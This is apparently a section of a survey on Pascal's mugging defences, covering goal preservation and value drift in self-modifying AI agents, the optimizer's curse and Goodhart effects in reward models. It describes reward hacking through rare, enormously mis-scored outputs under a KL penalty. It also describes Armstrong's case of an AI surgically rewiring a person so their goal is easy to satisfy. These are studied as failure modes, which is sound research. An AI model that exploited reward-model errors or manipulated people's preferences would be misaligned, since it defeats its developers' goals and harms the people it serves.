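The size of the penalty depends on how unusual the early version's position is. If the first version sets the goal and a million successors can only copy it, the prior for having that influence is about one in a million, a penalty of 20 bits. But if every version can change the goal it passes on, half of all versions can influence at least half of the chain, so the penalty for having that much influence is only one bit.

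Even 20 bits is easy to overcome. Suppose the agent's records show that it is the first version, and only one later version in a billion would see the same records by mistake. The evidence then favours being first by a billion to one, which outweighs the penalty by about 1,000 to 1. In general, with N successors and evidence of strength L, the chance of being first is about L/(N + L). Multiplying this by N gives the number of successors that the agent expects to affect. With L at one billion, the results are:

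| Successors | Penalty | Chance of being first, given the evidence | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 bits | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 1 billion | 30 bits | 50% | 500 million |
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 0.1% | 999 million |
| 10^100 | 332 bits | 10^−91 | 1 billion |

With a million successors, the penalty barely changes how much the agent should spend on protecting its goal. Once the number of successors far exceeds L, adding more makes almost no difference to the result. In the last row, the agent would choose a guaranteed benefit for two billion successors over a safeguard for the goals of all 10^100. If it really were the first version, it would give up about 5 × 10^90 times as much as it gained.

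The expected number affected follows the same curve as the bounded function N/(N + N0), with L in place of N0 and a ceiling of L instead of 1. Better evidence raises this ceiling, but nothing the agent learns can raise the ceiling of a bounded utility function. Under the penalty, protecting all of a given set of successors is also still worth twice as much as protecting half, whereas a bounded agent can saturate and stop caring about most of the people who depend on it.

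The agent's evidence that it is the first version may be weaker than it looks. If later versions often rerun the first one as a test, many agents will see records showing that they are the first. With one such rerun for every million successors, the records provide evidence of only about a million to one. The real first version would then value its influence at no more than about a million successors, however many it had. It might protect its goal poorly even though it reasoned correctly from what it could see.

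## Probability discounting

The leverage penalty lowers the agent's estimate of how likely the mugger is to keep his promise. Under probability discounting, the agent doesn't change its estimate but acts as if it were zero if it is below some threshold, however much the mugger promises.

### Choosing a threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed neglecting very small probabilities in the early 18th century, in response to the St Petersburg gamble. Monton (2019) revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door" with high probability. A person lives only once, and so has good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make that life go badly, even if its expected utility is high.

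Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* applies probability discounting to the St Petersburg gamble, which has prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. If an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10^30, only the first 99 results count. Each adds $1 to the expected value, so the agent values the gamble at $99.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists several suggested thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks it can differ from person to person.

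An agent with Monton's threshold would turn down Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of paying was one in 10 quadrillion. But it would still pay the mugger in the worked case, whose chance was one in a quadrillion. If the agent's utility is unbounded, a mugger whose chance of paying is just above the threshold can get anything from it by promising enough.

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala looks for a less arbitrary threshold. The agent multiplies the probability of a payoff by the number of such deals it could make in its lifetime. If the result is less than 1, the agent should not expect such a deal ever to pay off, so it ignores the deal. Someone who took one deal a second for 60 years would take about 1.9 billion of them. If each had a 1 in 10^21 chance of paying off, the chance of ever collecting would be about two in a trillion.

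In Sotala's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time. One action takes 5 units and succeeds 1% of the time, so the agent could try it 200 times and expect two successes. This is above the cut-off of one expected success, so the agent counts the action at its full value. Another action takes 3 units and succeeds once in 100 trillion attempts, so the agent ignores it, however large the prize. Sotala admits that this cut-off is probably too high, since an agent using it would see no reason to wear a seat belt. A more cautious agent could use 0.001 instead, but Sotala found no objective way to choose the number.

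### Outcomes, states and tails

An agent that ignores small probabilities also needs to know what they are probabilities of. Kosonen compares several answers using two gambles, restated here as lottery tickets. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Ticket B is the same except that it pays $100 on 50, so it is never worse than A and sometimes better. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 3%, a threshold far higher than anyone would recommend.

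*Naive discounting* removes unlikely outcomes and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. This removes the $100 prize from both tickets. Ticket A then has a 50 in 99 chance of $10 and ticket B only a 49 in 98 chance, so the agent picks A, the worse ticket.

*State discounting* removes unlikely states of the world instead. When the agent compares the two tickets, it ignores the numbers 50 and 51, because each marks a separate state with a 1% chance. The tickets are the same in the remaining states, so the agent breaks the tie by ordinary expected value and picks ticket B.

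*Tail discounting*, the refined version that Beckstead and Thomas discuss, orders the outcomes from worst to best and cuts 3% of the probability from each end. *Stochastic discounting* keeps the unlikely prize but shrinks it to the largest amount that the agent has at least a 3% chance of reaching, so here it treats $100 as $10. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) proposes trimming values at both ends in a similar way.

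| Rule | Ticket A | Ticket B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | $6.00 | $6.90 | B |
| Naive discounting | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| State discounting | $5.00 | $5.00 | B, on the tie-break |
| Tail discounting | $5.11 | $5.11 | B, on the tie-break |
| Stochastic discounting | $5.10 | $5.10 | B, on the tie-break |

Naive discounting fails here even with a tie-break, because the two values differ. State discounting fails if each ticket has its own draw. The states are then pairs of numbers, and once the agent removes the unlikely pairs, it again values ticket A at $5.05 and ticket B at $5.00, even though ticket B has the better chance of $100 and an equal chance of winning at least $10.

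State discounting can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 2% and there are three options:

- a long shot that pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2
- a certain $10
- a mixed ticket that pays $1,000 on the number 1 and $1 otherwise

The agent prefers the long shot to the certain $10 because a 2% chance is just large enough to count, which makes the long shot worth $20. It prefers the certain $10 to the mixed ticket because it ignores the 1% chance of $1,000. But it prefers the mixed ticket to the long shot, because in that comparison the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, each with a 1% chance. The agent ignores both and compares $1 with nothing.

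Naive discounting depends heavily on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Pruss imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that a naive discounter would ignore it. Ignoring only the highest and lowest payoffs solves this, because the middle of the range remains.

### A small risk at every modification

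Value drift can result from many risks that are each too small for the agent to consider. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 10^−5, and each time it modifies itself it has a 10^−6 chance of losing its goal. If it judges each modification separately, it ignores the risk every time. Over a million modifications, the chance of losing the goal is about 63%.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would give up as much as a millionth of its goal's value for a check that removed the risk from one modification. The discounting agent would run the check only as a tie-break, if doing so sacrificed nothing.

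A lower threshold would help. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million modifications, the agent must not ignore any risk above about 10^−8. Bostrom's mugger has a 10^−16 chance of paying, so with any threshold between these two numbers, such as Monton's, the agent would refuse him and this kind of drift would still be rare. But a longer chain of modifications would need a lower threshold, which would make the agent vulnerable to muggers with smaller chances of paying.

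In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan suggests setting an AI agent's threshold at or above the probability that its own reasoning has failed, which might be 10^−10 or less. Razdan argues that if a claim is less likely than such a failure, the failure better explains any apparent evidence for the claim. At 10^−10, a million ignored risks would add up to at most 0.01%. However, Razdan leaves sequences of decisions to future work. A threshold that matches the agent's failure rate would also be much higher for an unreliable agent, which is the kind most likely to drift.

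Probability discounting does not protect against losses that are small but certain. If each rewrite loses 0.1% of the agent's remaining value, there is no small probability to ignore. The collapse at step 918 that Tětek and colleagues describe is also certain, so a threshold on probabilities would not stop the first agent from accepting it.

### Judging the whole plan at once

The obvious remedy for repeated risks, which Pruss recommends, is to apply the threshold to a whole plan instead of to each decision. A plan to make a million unchecked modifications has a 63% chance of losing the goal, which is above any sensible threshold.

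How well this works depends on the type of discounting. This comparison is an inference from Kosonen's definitions. Suppose each check takes little effort and removes the risk from one modification. With tail discounting, the agent adds checks to its plan until the total remaining risk is below 10^−5. At that point, all the outcomes in which it loses its goal lie in the tail it ignores. It might leave about ten of the million modifications unchecked, which is a good result.

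With state discounting, the agent's preferences can form a cycle. It prefers checking all but one modification to checking them all, because the skipped check would matter only in a state with a one-in-a-million chance. By the same reasoning, it prefers skipping two checks to skipping one, and so on up to skipping them all. But it also prefers checking everything to checking nothing, because those two plans differ in a state with a 63% chance.

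Even with tail discounting, the agent has to predict how many modifications lie ahead and how risky they are. It also has to stick to its plan. If each successor applied the threshold afresh, it would again skip the check, and the risk would build up as before.

The agent must also count its successors' modifications as well as its own. Under Sotala's rule with a cut-off of 0.001, the agent starts to consider a one-in-a-million risk per modification once the chain reaches 1,000 modifications, when the total risk is only about 0.1%. But if each version modifies itself once and considers only its own lifetime, the expected number of losses stays at one in a million, so every version ignores the risk. Sotala leaves open whether the relevant lifetime is that of an individual or a whole species, and a chain of successors raises the same question.

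Taking the longer view also makes the agent easier to mug. Suppose 100 billion muggers approach it, each with an independent 10^−16 chance of paying out. A policy of paying them all has about a 10^−5 chance of at least one payoff, enough to reach the threshold. Pruss regards this as an advantage because, if people might live forever and keep receiving the same small chance of an enormous benefit, refusing every time would almost certainly lose them an infinite amount.

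The philosopher Michael Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents, when considering a long series of decisions, would prefer to maximise expected value in each one. If so, agents who consider the whole series have much less reason to ignore probabilities below a threshold.

A single mugger can also get around tail discounting by offering to change a probability that is already substantial. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that most practical choices are like this. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which might already be around 50%. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a future worth 100 quadrillion units, and the mugger offers to raise that chance by one in a quadrillion for 20 units. Neither the good future nor its absence is unlikely enough to fall in the tails,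 so the agent counts the full expected gain of 100 units and pays.

The agent protects its goal for the same reason it pays the stranger. Once it expects a substantial risk of losing the goal, it gives full weight to a one-in-a-million reduction in that risk. Tarsney proves that no theory can reject all trades of this kind while satisfying three plausible principles: preferences are not circular, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike such trades should accept that some options cannot be ranked against each other, so an agent need not prefer either the sure gain or the long shot.

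### Giving up the goal in a rare branch

A threshold can also lead an agent to disregard its goal in situations it considers unlikely. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that sees one of two signals, α or β, at the first step. Signal α has a probability of ε(1−γ), which is 0.0001 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. After either signal, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every later step if it responds with action a, and nothing if it responds with action b.

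The agent begins with a policy of always choosing a. It could replace this with a policy that chooses b after α, which would lose 99 units if α appears. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 99 = 0.0099, which is less than ε, so an ε-optimizer might accept the change.

As printed, the example puts the loss after β instead, which seems to be a slip. β is almost certain to appear, so the expected loss would be about 99, and no agent with an ε of 0.01 could accept it. The example works if the two signals are swapped.

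An agent that made no errors and ignored no probabilities, however small, would reject the change. If it ignored probabilities below one in 100,000, it would still protect its goal after signal α, but it might abandon the goal after any signal less likely than that.

For an agent that does make errors, a threshold adds to the branches in which it can abandon its goal, and the proportional increase is larger the more careful the agent would otherwise be. With ε at 0.01, those branches can have a total probability of about 10^−4 without a threshold, and tail discounting with a threshold of 10^−5 raises that total by roughly a tenth. With ε at 10^−6, the total without a threshold is about 10^−8, and the same threshold makes it about a thousand times larger. These figures extend the example of Tětek and colleagues and do not come from their paper.

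State discounting could be much worse, because it limits the probability of each branch the agent ignores but not their total probability. Suppose there are 100,000 rare signals, each with a probability of 5 in a million and each leading to a slightly different utility. Because the utilities differ, the agent treats the signals as separate states and ignores them all. It could then plan to abandon its goal if any of them appears, and there is a 50% chance that one will.

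The size of the loss matters to an ε-optimizer but not to a discounter. If the goal were worth ten times as much and ε stayed the same, the ε-optimizer could abandon it only in branches with a tenth as much total probability as before. The discounter's threshold would not change.

### Paying to keep a bad gamble

Tail and stochastic discounting avoid the dominance failures and the circular preferences, but an agent that uses them is still vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Kosonen's main example exploits a violation of the independence axiom, which requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed in the same way with a third.

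Suppose an agent uses stochastic discounting with a 2% threshold and holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. In the other 2% of cases, a coin toss decides whether the agent wins $1 or loses $1 million. Overall, the ticket has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Because 1% is below the threshold, the agent ignores the loss and values the ticket at 99 cents.

If the agent has to face the coin toss, however, it will have a 50% chance of losing $1 million, which it cannot ignore. A trader has promised to let it out of the toss at that point, free of charge, and the agent knows that it would accept. Its ticket therefore gives it, in effect, a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 98 cents.

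The trader now offers to cancel the promise for half a cent. Without the swap, the ticket is worth about 98.5 cents after the fee, so the agent pays. It could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing the swap later. It has paid to give up its only way to avoid the coin toss, and it would have done so however large the possible loss.

The agent could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to refuse the swap and keeping to that plan. But then, if the toss came up, it would have to choose a gamble with a 50% chance of losing $1 million and a 50% chance of winning $1 instead of nothing. Kosonen argues that no reasonable view recommends this. Under another policy, self-regulation, the agent avoids any choice that might lead it to follow a plan it would reject if it could pick any plan directly. This doesn't help here, because both paying and not paying lead to such a plan.

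An agent that ignored its own future choices would keep the ticket and refuse to pay the fee, but Kosonen shows that a trader could exploit it by offering the trades the other way round. It would also be vulnerable to a series of escalating bets. With the threshold just below 1%, the agent accepts a 1% chance of $10 at the risk of losing a cent. If it wins, it swaps the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it swaps that for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each bet's chance of winning is above the threshold, but the chance of winning all three is one in a million. A mugger could sell an agent a chance far below its threshold in the same way.

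Defenders of discounting can reply that the agent in the money pump never really had the option of keeping its ticket for free, because it was always going to accept the swap. Kosonen answers that the agent's preferences are the problem, since with different preferences it would have had that option. But money pumps don't clearly favour the main rival to discounting, because agents with unbounded utility are also open to them. Kosonen notes that these agents violate versions of the independence axiom that cover infinitely many possibilities.

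### Seat belts, diseases and asteroids

Many sensible precautions protect people against risks that are small on each occasion. A commenter on Sotala's post imagined that eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers each disease separately would ignore them all, but the chance of getting at least one is high. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen makes the same point about time. The risk of a catastrophic pandemic between 1 and 2 p.m. on a particular day in 2055 may be tiny, but it would be mad to ignore pandemics because the risk in each hour is tiny.

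One solution is to treat outcomes with the same utility as one outcome. Kosonen doubts that this is enough for naive discounting, because each extra second of life before the disaster might add a little utility and so create a new outcome. Tail discounting handles the case better, because the disaster is in neither tail if the agent thinks that both better and worse results are reasonably likely.

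Another commenter proposed an "Inverse Lottery", in which 10,000 people take tickets, one of them pays $20,000, and the rest receive $1 each. If everyone ignored a one-in-10,000 chance, they would all play and the organiser would make $10,001.

Rethink Priorities discusses a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people can each make a moderate sacrifice that independently reduces the risk by one in a billion. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts. The million unchecked modifications raise the same problem, except that the small chances are spread across steps instead of people.

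Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent that excludes a state no longer cares how unlikely it is or how bad it would be. Such an agent would treat a rewrite with a one-in-a-million risk to its goal the same as one with a one-in-a-billion risk. A tie-break would make it choose the safer rewrite if everything else were equal, but even a slight saving could make it choose the riskier one.

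Some defenders reply that the threshold should be much lower than the probabilities of everyday risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a helmet or a seat belt is reasonable, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff. Another possible reply is to group similar decisions together, because the chance of a crash may be tiny on one journey but is not tiny over a lifetime of journeys.

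A sharp threshold can still make behaviour change abruptly. Under Sotala's rule, someone who lives 80 years might devote everything to preventing a disaster that happens on average every 79.99 years, but would ignore it if it happened every 80.01 years. One commenter replied that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so their concern should fade gradually as the disaster becomes rarer. Another had considered a gradual cut-off, but realised that for a bad enough disaster, this would only move the jump to a rarer event.

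Rethink Priorities offers a more promising defence that separates known chances from vague guesses. The chance of 30 heads in a row is small but known exactly, while the chance that a mugger has magic powers is a guess. No evidence could help the agent choose between one in a quadrillion and one in 10 quadrillion. On this view, an agent may ignore a probability when its evidence is too coarse to support any particular number. The threshold is then less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is.

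This would also help with some kinds of drift. If engineers have measured a fault that corrupts an agent's goal once in a million modifications, the agent knows the exact probability and has no reason to ignore it. But it might have only a vague guess about how likely it is to gradually reinterpret its goal under a new design. If it rounded that guess down to zero, it would neglect the risks it understood least.

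### Replacing the threshold with stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule with no threshold, under which an agent must reject stochastically dominated options but may choose freely among the rest. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Ticket B, for example, dominates ticket A.

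Dominance may seem too weak a test to guide ordinary choices. A coin toss that wins 3 units or loses 1 is a good bet, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, which can't lead to a loss. Tarsney replies that an agent concerned with the total value in the world is uncertain about most of that total, whatever it chooses.

The bet can bring the total below a given level only if the agent loses and the rest of the world is less than 1 unit above that level. It can bring the total up to that level if the agent wins and the rest of the world is up to 3 units below it. If the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread widely and smoothly enough, the 3-unit range is almost three times as likely as the 1-unit range. The bet then makes the total more likely to reach any given level, so the agent must take it.

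Paying the mugger 20 units for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance can't raise the probability that total value reaches any given level by more than one in a quadrillion. But it almost certainly lowers the total by 20 units, which brings it below a given level if the value of the rest of the world is less than 20 units above that level. Unless the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread over at least 20 quadrillion units, there is some level that paying makes the agent less likely to reach. The agent may then either refuse or pay, which fits Tarsney's intuition that accepting such long shots is optional, not irrational. An agent with enough uncertainty about the rest of the world would have to pay.

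The same test can require an agent to guard against drift, though Tarsney does not discuss this. Suppose a check reduces value by 0.00001 units but removes a one-in-a-million risk of losing 100 units. If the agent's uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world is spread smoothly over a range much wider than 100 units, running the check raises the chance of reaching any given level of total value. The agent must then run the check at every modification, even though the risk is small. If it knew the value of the rest of the world almost exactly, the check would be optional, and the agent could skip it a million times without breaking the rule.

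## Where the two problems overlap

The three defences do little against gradual drift, because none of its steps involves an enormous payoff. But an agent can also lose its goal in a single step, through one very bad choice or a stranger's bargain. One huge number can then determine the agent's decision, as it does in Pascal's mugging.

### Choosing the most overrated option

If an agent estimates the value of several plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even if its estimates are right on average. This is because an overestimated plan is more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three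 estimates averages 0.85, so the option the agent picks is worth, on average, 0.85 less than it estimated.

With 1,000 worthless options, the winner looks worth about 3.2. This figure grows slowly with the number of options, N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N), which is 3.7 for 1,000 options and 5.3 for a million. The curse is weaker when one option is clearly the best, since that option would probably win even without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some earlier figures.

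When the agent chooses among possible successors, it tends to build the one it has most overrated, and that successor may not share the agent's goal. This change would be unintended and could be just as bad as value drift, though it isn't drift in the usual sense because it would be sudden. Theorem 7 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no single choice falls far short of the best.

### Errors with heavy tails

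A normal distribution rarely produces extreme values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than exponentially as *x* grows, so extreme errors are much more common. For illustration, take errors whose chance of exceeding *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³, shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of N worthless options then has these average estimates:

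| Worthless options | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

When an agent's estimation errors are heavy-tailed, a longer search mostly finds options with bigger errors. One enormous number then dominates the agent's choice, much as in Pascal's mugging, except that the number comes from the agent rather than a mugger.

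*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) studies this problem in a common setup where a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The paper assumes that an answer's true value has a fixed maximum and that scoring errors don't depend on the true value. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen answer gets closer to the best possible as N grows. If they are heavy-tailed, its true value eventually falls back to that of an answer picked at random. A limit on true value therefore gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors.

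In their tests on public data, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also found one such failure in a controlled test on math problems, where a reward model scored the answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy was highest with four candidates and about six percentage points lower with 256.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that normal errors can do similar damage to heavy-tailed ones if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, but the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.25 points larger. By the paper's formula, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly 3,000 candidates.

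These are cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure higher is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low, so maximising the measure drives the true value to its minimum.

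### What each defence does to a large error

Capping an option's estimated value limits what the agent will give up for it. With a cap of 3, an agent facing the 1,000 worthless options would give up at most 3 for the one it picks, instead of about 14. But about 15 of the options would reach the cap, and the agent would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

The cap can still improve the choice. Suppose the list also includes one option that is really worth 5, and the agent estimates it correctly. Without a cap, some worthless option almost always looks better, so the agent picks the good one only about 0.6% of the time. With the cap, the good one ties with the others, and the agent picks it about 7% of the time. If the tied options are possible successors, the agent will still usually build a bad one.

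A smooth ceiling such as 1 − exp(−N/N0) creates no exact ties, but it also leaves the ranking of single estimates unchanged. Gui and colleagues point out that picking the highest score depends only on the order of the scores, which any strictly increasing function preserves. The ceiling affects how much the agent will give up for the winner and which gambles it prefers, but the most overrated option still ranks first until the differences are too small for the agent to detect.

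Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates before comparing them, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A plan with an estimate of 10 and a typical error of 3 has a corrected estimate of 10 × 1/(1 + 3²) = 1. A second plan with an estimate of 2 and a typical error of 0.5 has a corrected estimate of 1.6, so the agent prefers the second plan.

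The leverage penalty is a correction of this kind for claims about how many people an act affects. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes a similar rule, the "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which limits the product of any event's probability and utility. Either rule would help if the agent received a faulty report that a plan could save 10^30 lives. The leverage penalty would not help if the agent overrated the quality of those lives or made an arithmetic mistake after applying the penalty.

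Probability discounting helps only if the overestimate depends on an improbable outcome. If an agent is almost certain that a worthless plan is worth 14, discounting improbable outcomes won't correct its estimate.

### Rare outcomes with enormous scores

Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can then reach any average score and stay arbitrarily close to the starting model without being any more useful.

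To do this, it behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces something with an enormous, mistaken score. Suppose the starting model's chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³. Each row below is a way to add at least 10 points to the average:

| Mistaken score | How often the trained model reaches it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

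The rarer the mistake, the smaller the loss from the change. These figures are illustrative and based on the method in the proof, which has the same structure as Pascal's mugging in that nearly all the expected reward comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

A cap of 100 on each score would rule out the last two rows. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward function prevents the failure, but a cap on the *average* score does not prevent it. Once the average is near the cap, a higher score brings almost no benefit, so training favours whichever policy reaches the cap with the least divergence. The cap therefore has to apply to outcomes before the agent averages them, as it does with bounded utility.

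Probability discounting is less reliable. A threshold of one in 10,000 would remove the last row, but the model could produce a score of a billion slightly more often than once in 10,000 times. This would add about 100,000 points to the average, with a divergence of only about 0.005.

Capping an agent's rewards can do harm when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. Its profits and losses can be enormous, but an agent with clipped rewards would treat all those beyond the cap as equal. Clipping does less harm when the reward was never the real goal. For example, researchers who train AI on Atari games routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

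Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. The researchers also searched for text strings that one of the models would score unusually highly. A language model that used the best string they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They could not search every possible string, and they expect that future reward models may have heavier tails.

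Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this uncertainty calls for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. Training always leaves some error, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops early. The written objective also only approximates what the developers want. Since nobody can state the true goal exactly, nobody can measure how heavy-tailed the gap between it and the written objective is, or find the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

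This argument is strongest where nobody can check the results. For questions with verifiable answers, Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on N and the other half to confirm that the limit helped. Even so, they warn against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising. In one of their simulations, the errors had tails heavy enough to cause an eventual decline, but no decline appeared with up to 512 candidates.

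A limit on optimisation can also fail if a large error lies close to the starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates this in a small mathematical model. A tightly restricted method of raising the score found a nearby error and reached a score of 0.87, while the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Another partial remedy is to choose at random among several high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on AI models that control robots and found a modest benefit.

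### Rewiring a person to obtain the reward

In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a case where the error concerns the goal itself. An AI tries to give a person what they want, which it infers from their behaviour. It could also perform brain surgery that makes the person behave however it chooses. Any behaviour perfectly serves some goal, so the AI could pick a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy.

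The sensible interpretation is that the surgery overrode what the person wanted. But an AI that never assigns a probability of zero will assign some probability, *p*, to the possibility that the behaviour after surgery shows the person's true goal. Let Ω be the most value the AI could get from any goal it might give the person. Under Armstrong's simplified condition, the AI operates if *p* × Ω exceeds the value it could get by serving the person's ordinary goal. If the ordinary goal is worth 100 and *p* is one in a million, the AI operates once Ω exceeds 100 million.

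A commenter doubted that this was a real mugging, because the examples seemed to involve ordinary, limited gains. The size of Ω depends on which goals the AI considers possible, so Ω can be enormous if those include goals with enormous numerical rewards.

Armstrong suggests dividing every goal's reward by the most value the AI could get from it. The ordinary goal and the artificial one would then both have a maximum of 1, and surgery would be worth only a millionth of that. But Armstrong is unsure that doing this once, at the start, would always work. Repeating it as the AI learned would make the AI's plans inconsistent over time.

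A shared ceiling on all the possible goals would give weaker protection. If the ordinary goal were so difficult that the AI could achieve less than a millionth of its maximum, a one-in-a-million chance of a full score would still have a higher expected value. Probability discounting would prevent the surgery only if its threshold were above *p*. The leverage penalty wouldn't apply, because the surgery affects only one person. These comparisons are inferences from Armstrong's condition.

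The surgery would be deliberate, so by the definition used here it is a form of wireheading, not value drift. The practical effect is similar, because the AI stops serving the goal its designers meant it to learn.

### A mugger who asks for the agent's goal

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a villain with a "neuroscanner" that can read an agent's utility function. The villain threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different utility function. The agent would prefer to pretend it had changed, but the scanner would detect this. If the threat is credible, adopting the new utility function best serves the agent's current one.

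A mugger could make the same demand with a threat or promise that is almost certainly empty. Suppose an agent expects to save a million lives if it keeps its goal. A stranger asks it to care only about paperclips and promises to save N other lives in return. The agent puts the chance that he is honest at one in a quadrillion. Without a defence, it accepts once N exceeds 10^21, and its goal changes without any corrupted code or accumulated errors.

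Bounded utility prevents this because the offer can add at most one quadrillionth to the agent's expected utility, while its present goal is worth about 0.63 under the exponential function with N0 at one million lives. The limit on N0 can also be much higher than in the original mugging. An agent asked to sacrifice one life refuses only if N0 is below about 10^15, but for a million lives the limit is about 10^21. But the agent becomes vulnerable if it expects its goal to achieve almost nothing more.

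With the leverage penalty, an offer that comes with a 40-bit story is worth about a trillionth of a life, however large N is. The agent would need evidence of about 10^18 to 1 before it gave up its goal. Without the added penalty for complexity, evidence of a billion to one would be enough, even though the agent would still think the mugger was almost certainly lying.

Probability discounting works if the chance that the mugger is honest is below the threshold, but the same ways of getting around a threshold work here as in the original mugging.

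None of the defences blocks a deal with someone who is probably telling the truth, and a series of such deals can still ruin the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips. To ally with an AI that wants thumbtacks, it adopts a new goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its goal.

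Suppose war would leave ten of each item, while surrender would leave 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared goal, war is worth 10 and surrender is worth 15, so the AI surrenders. It chose both changes freely, and each served its goal at the time, but it now works against its original goal.

Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AI first changes its utility function, it could protect itself by including a large penalty for any later change that the original function would count as a loss. However, this penalty could make it a less attractive ally, because the thumbtack AI wants a partner with a lasting commitment to thumbtacks and may not trust one that is still guided by its old goal.

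### Rewriting a goal to resist muggers

An agent without a defence might give itself one by changing its utility function. Miller and colleagues list three changes that could help. The agent could come to dislike giving in to muggers (the printed text says the opposite, apparently by mistake), come to enjoy taking revenge on them, or stop caring about the improbable harms they threaten. To discourage muggers, it would have to make the change public.

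It isn't clear that the agent would choose to make this change. It judges the change by its present utility function, which still gives enormous weight to the tiny chance that some mugger is genuine. Suppose such a mugger might threaten N lives. If he would leave alone an agent known to refuse, the change saves N lives, but if he would carry out the threat anyway, it loses them. Since N is the same in both cases, the decision depends on which of these two very unlikely cases is more likely. The five dollars that the agent would stop losing to frauds hardly matter.

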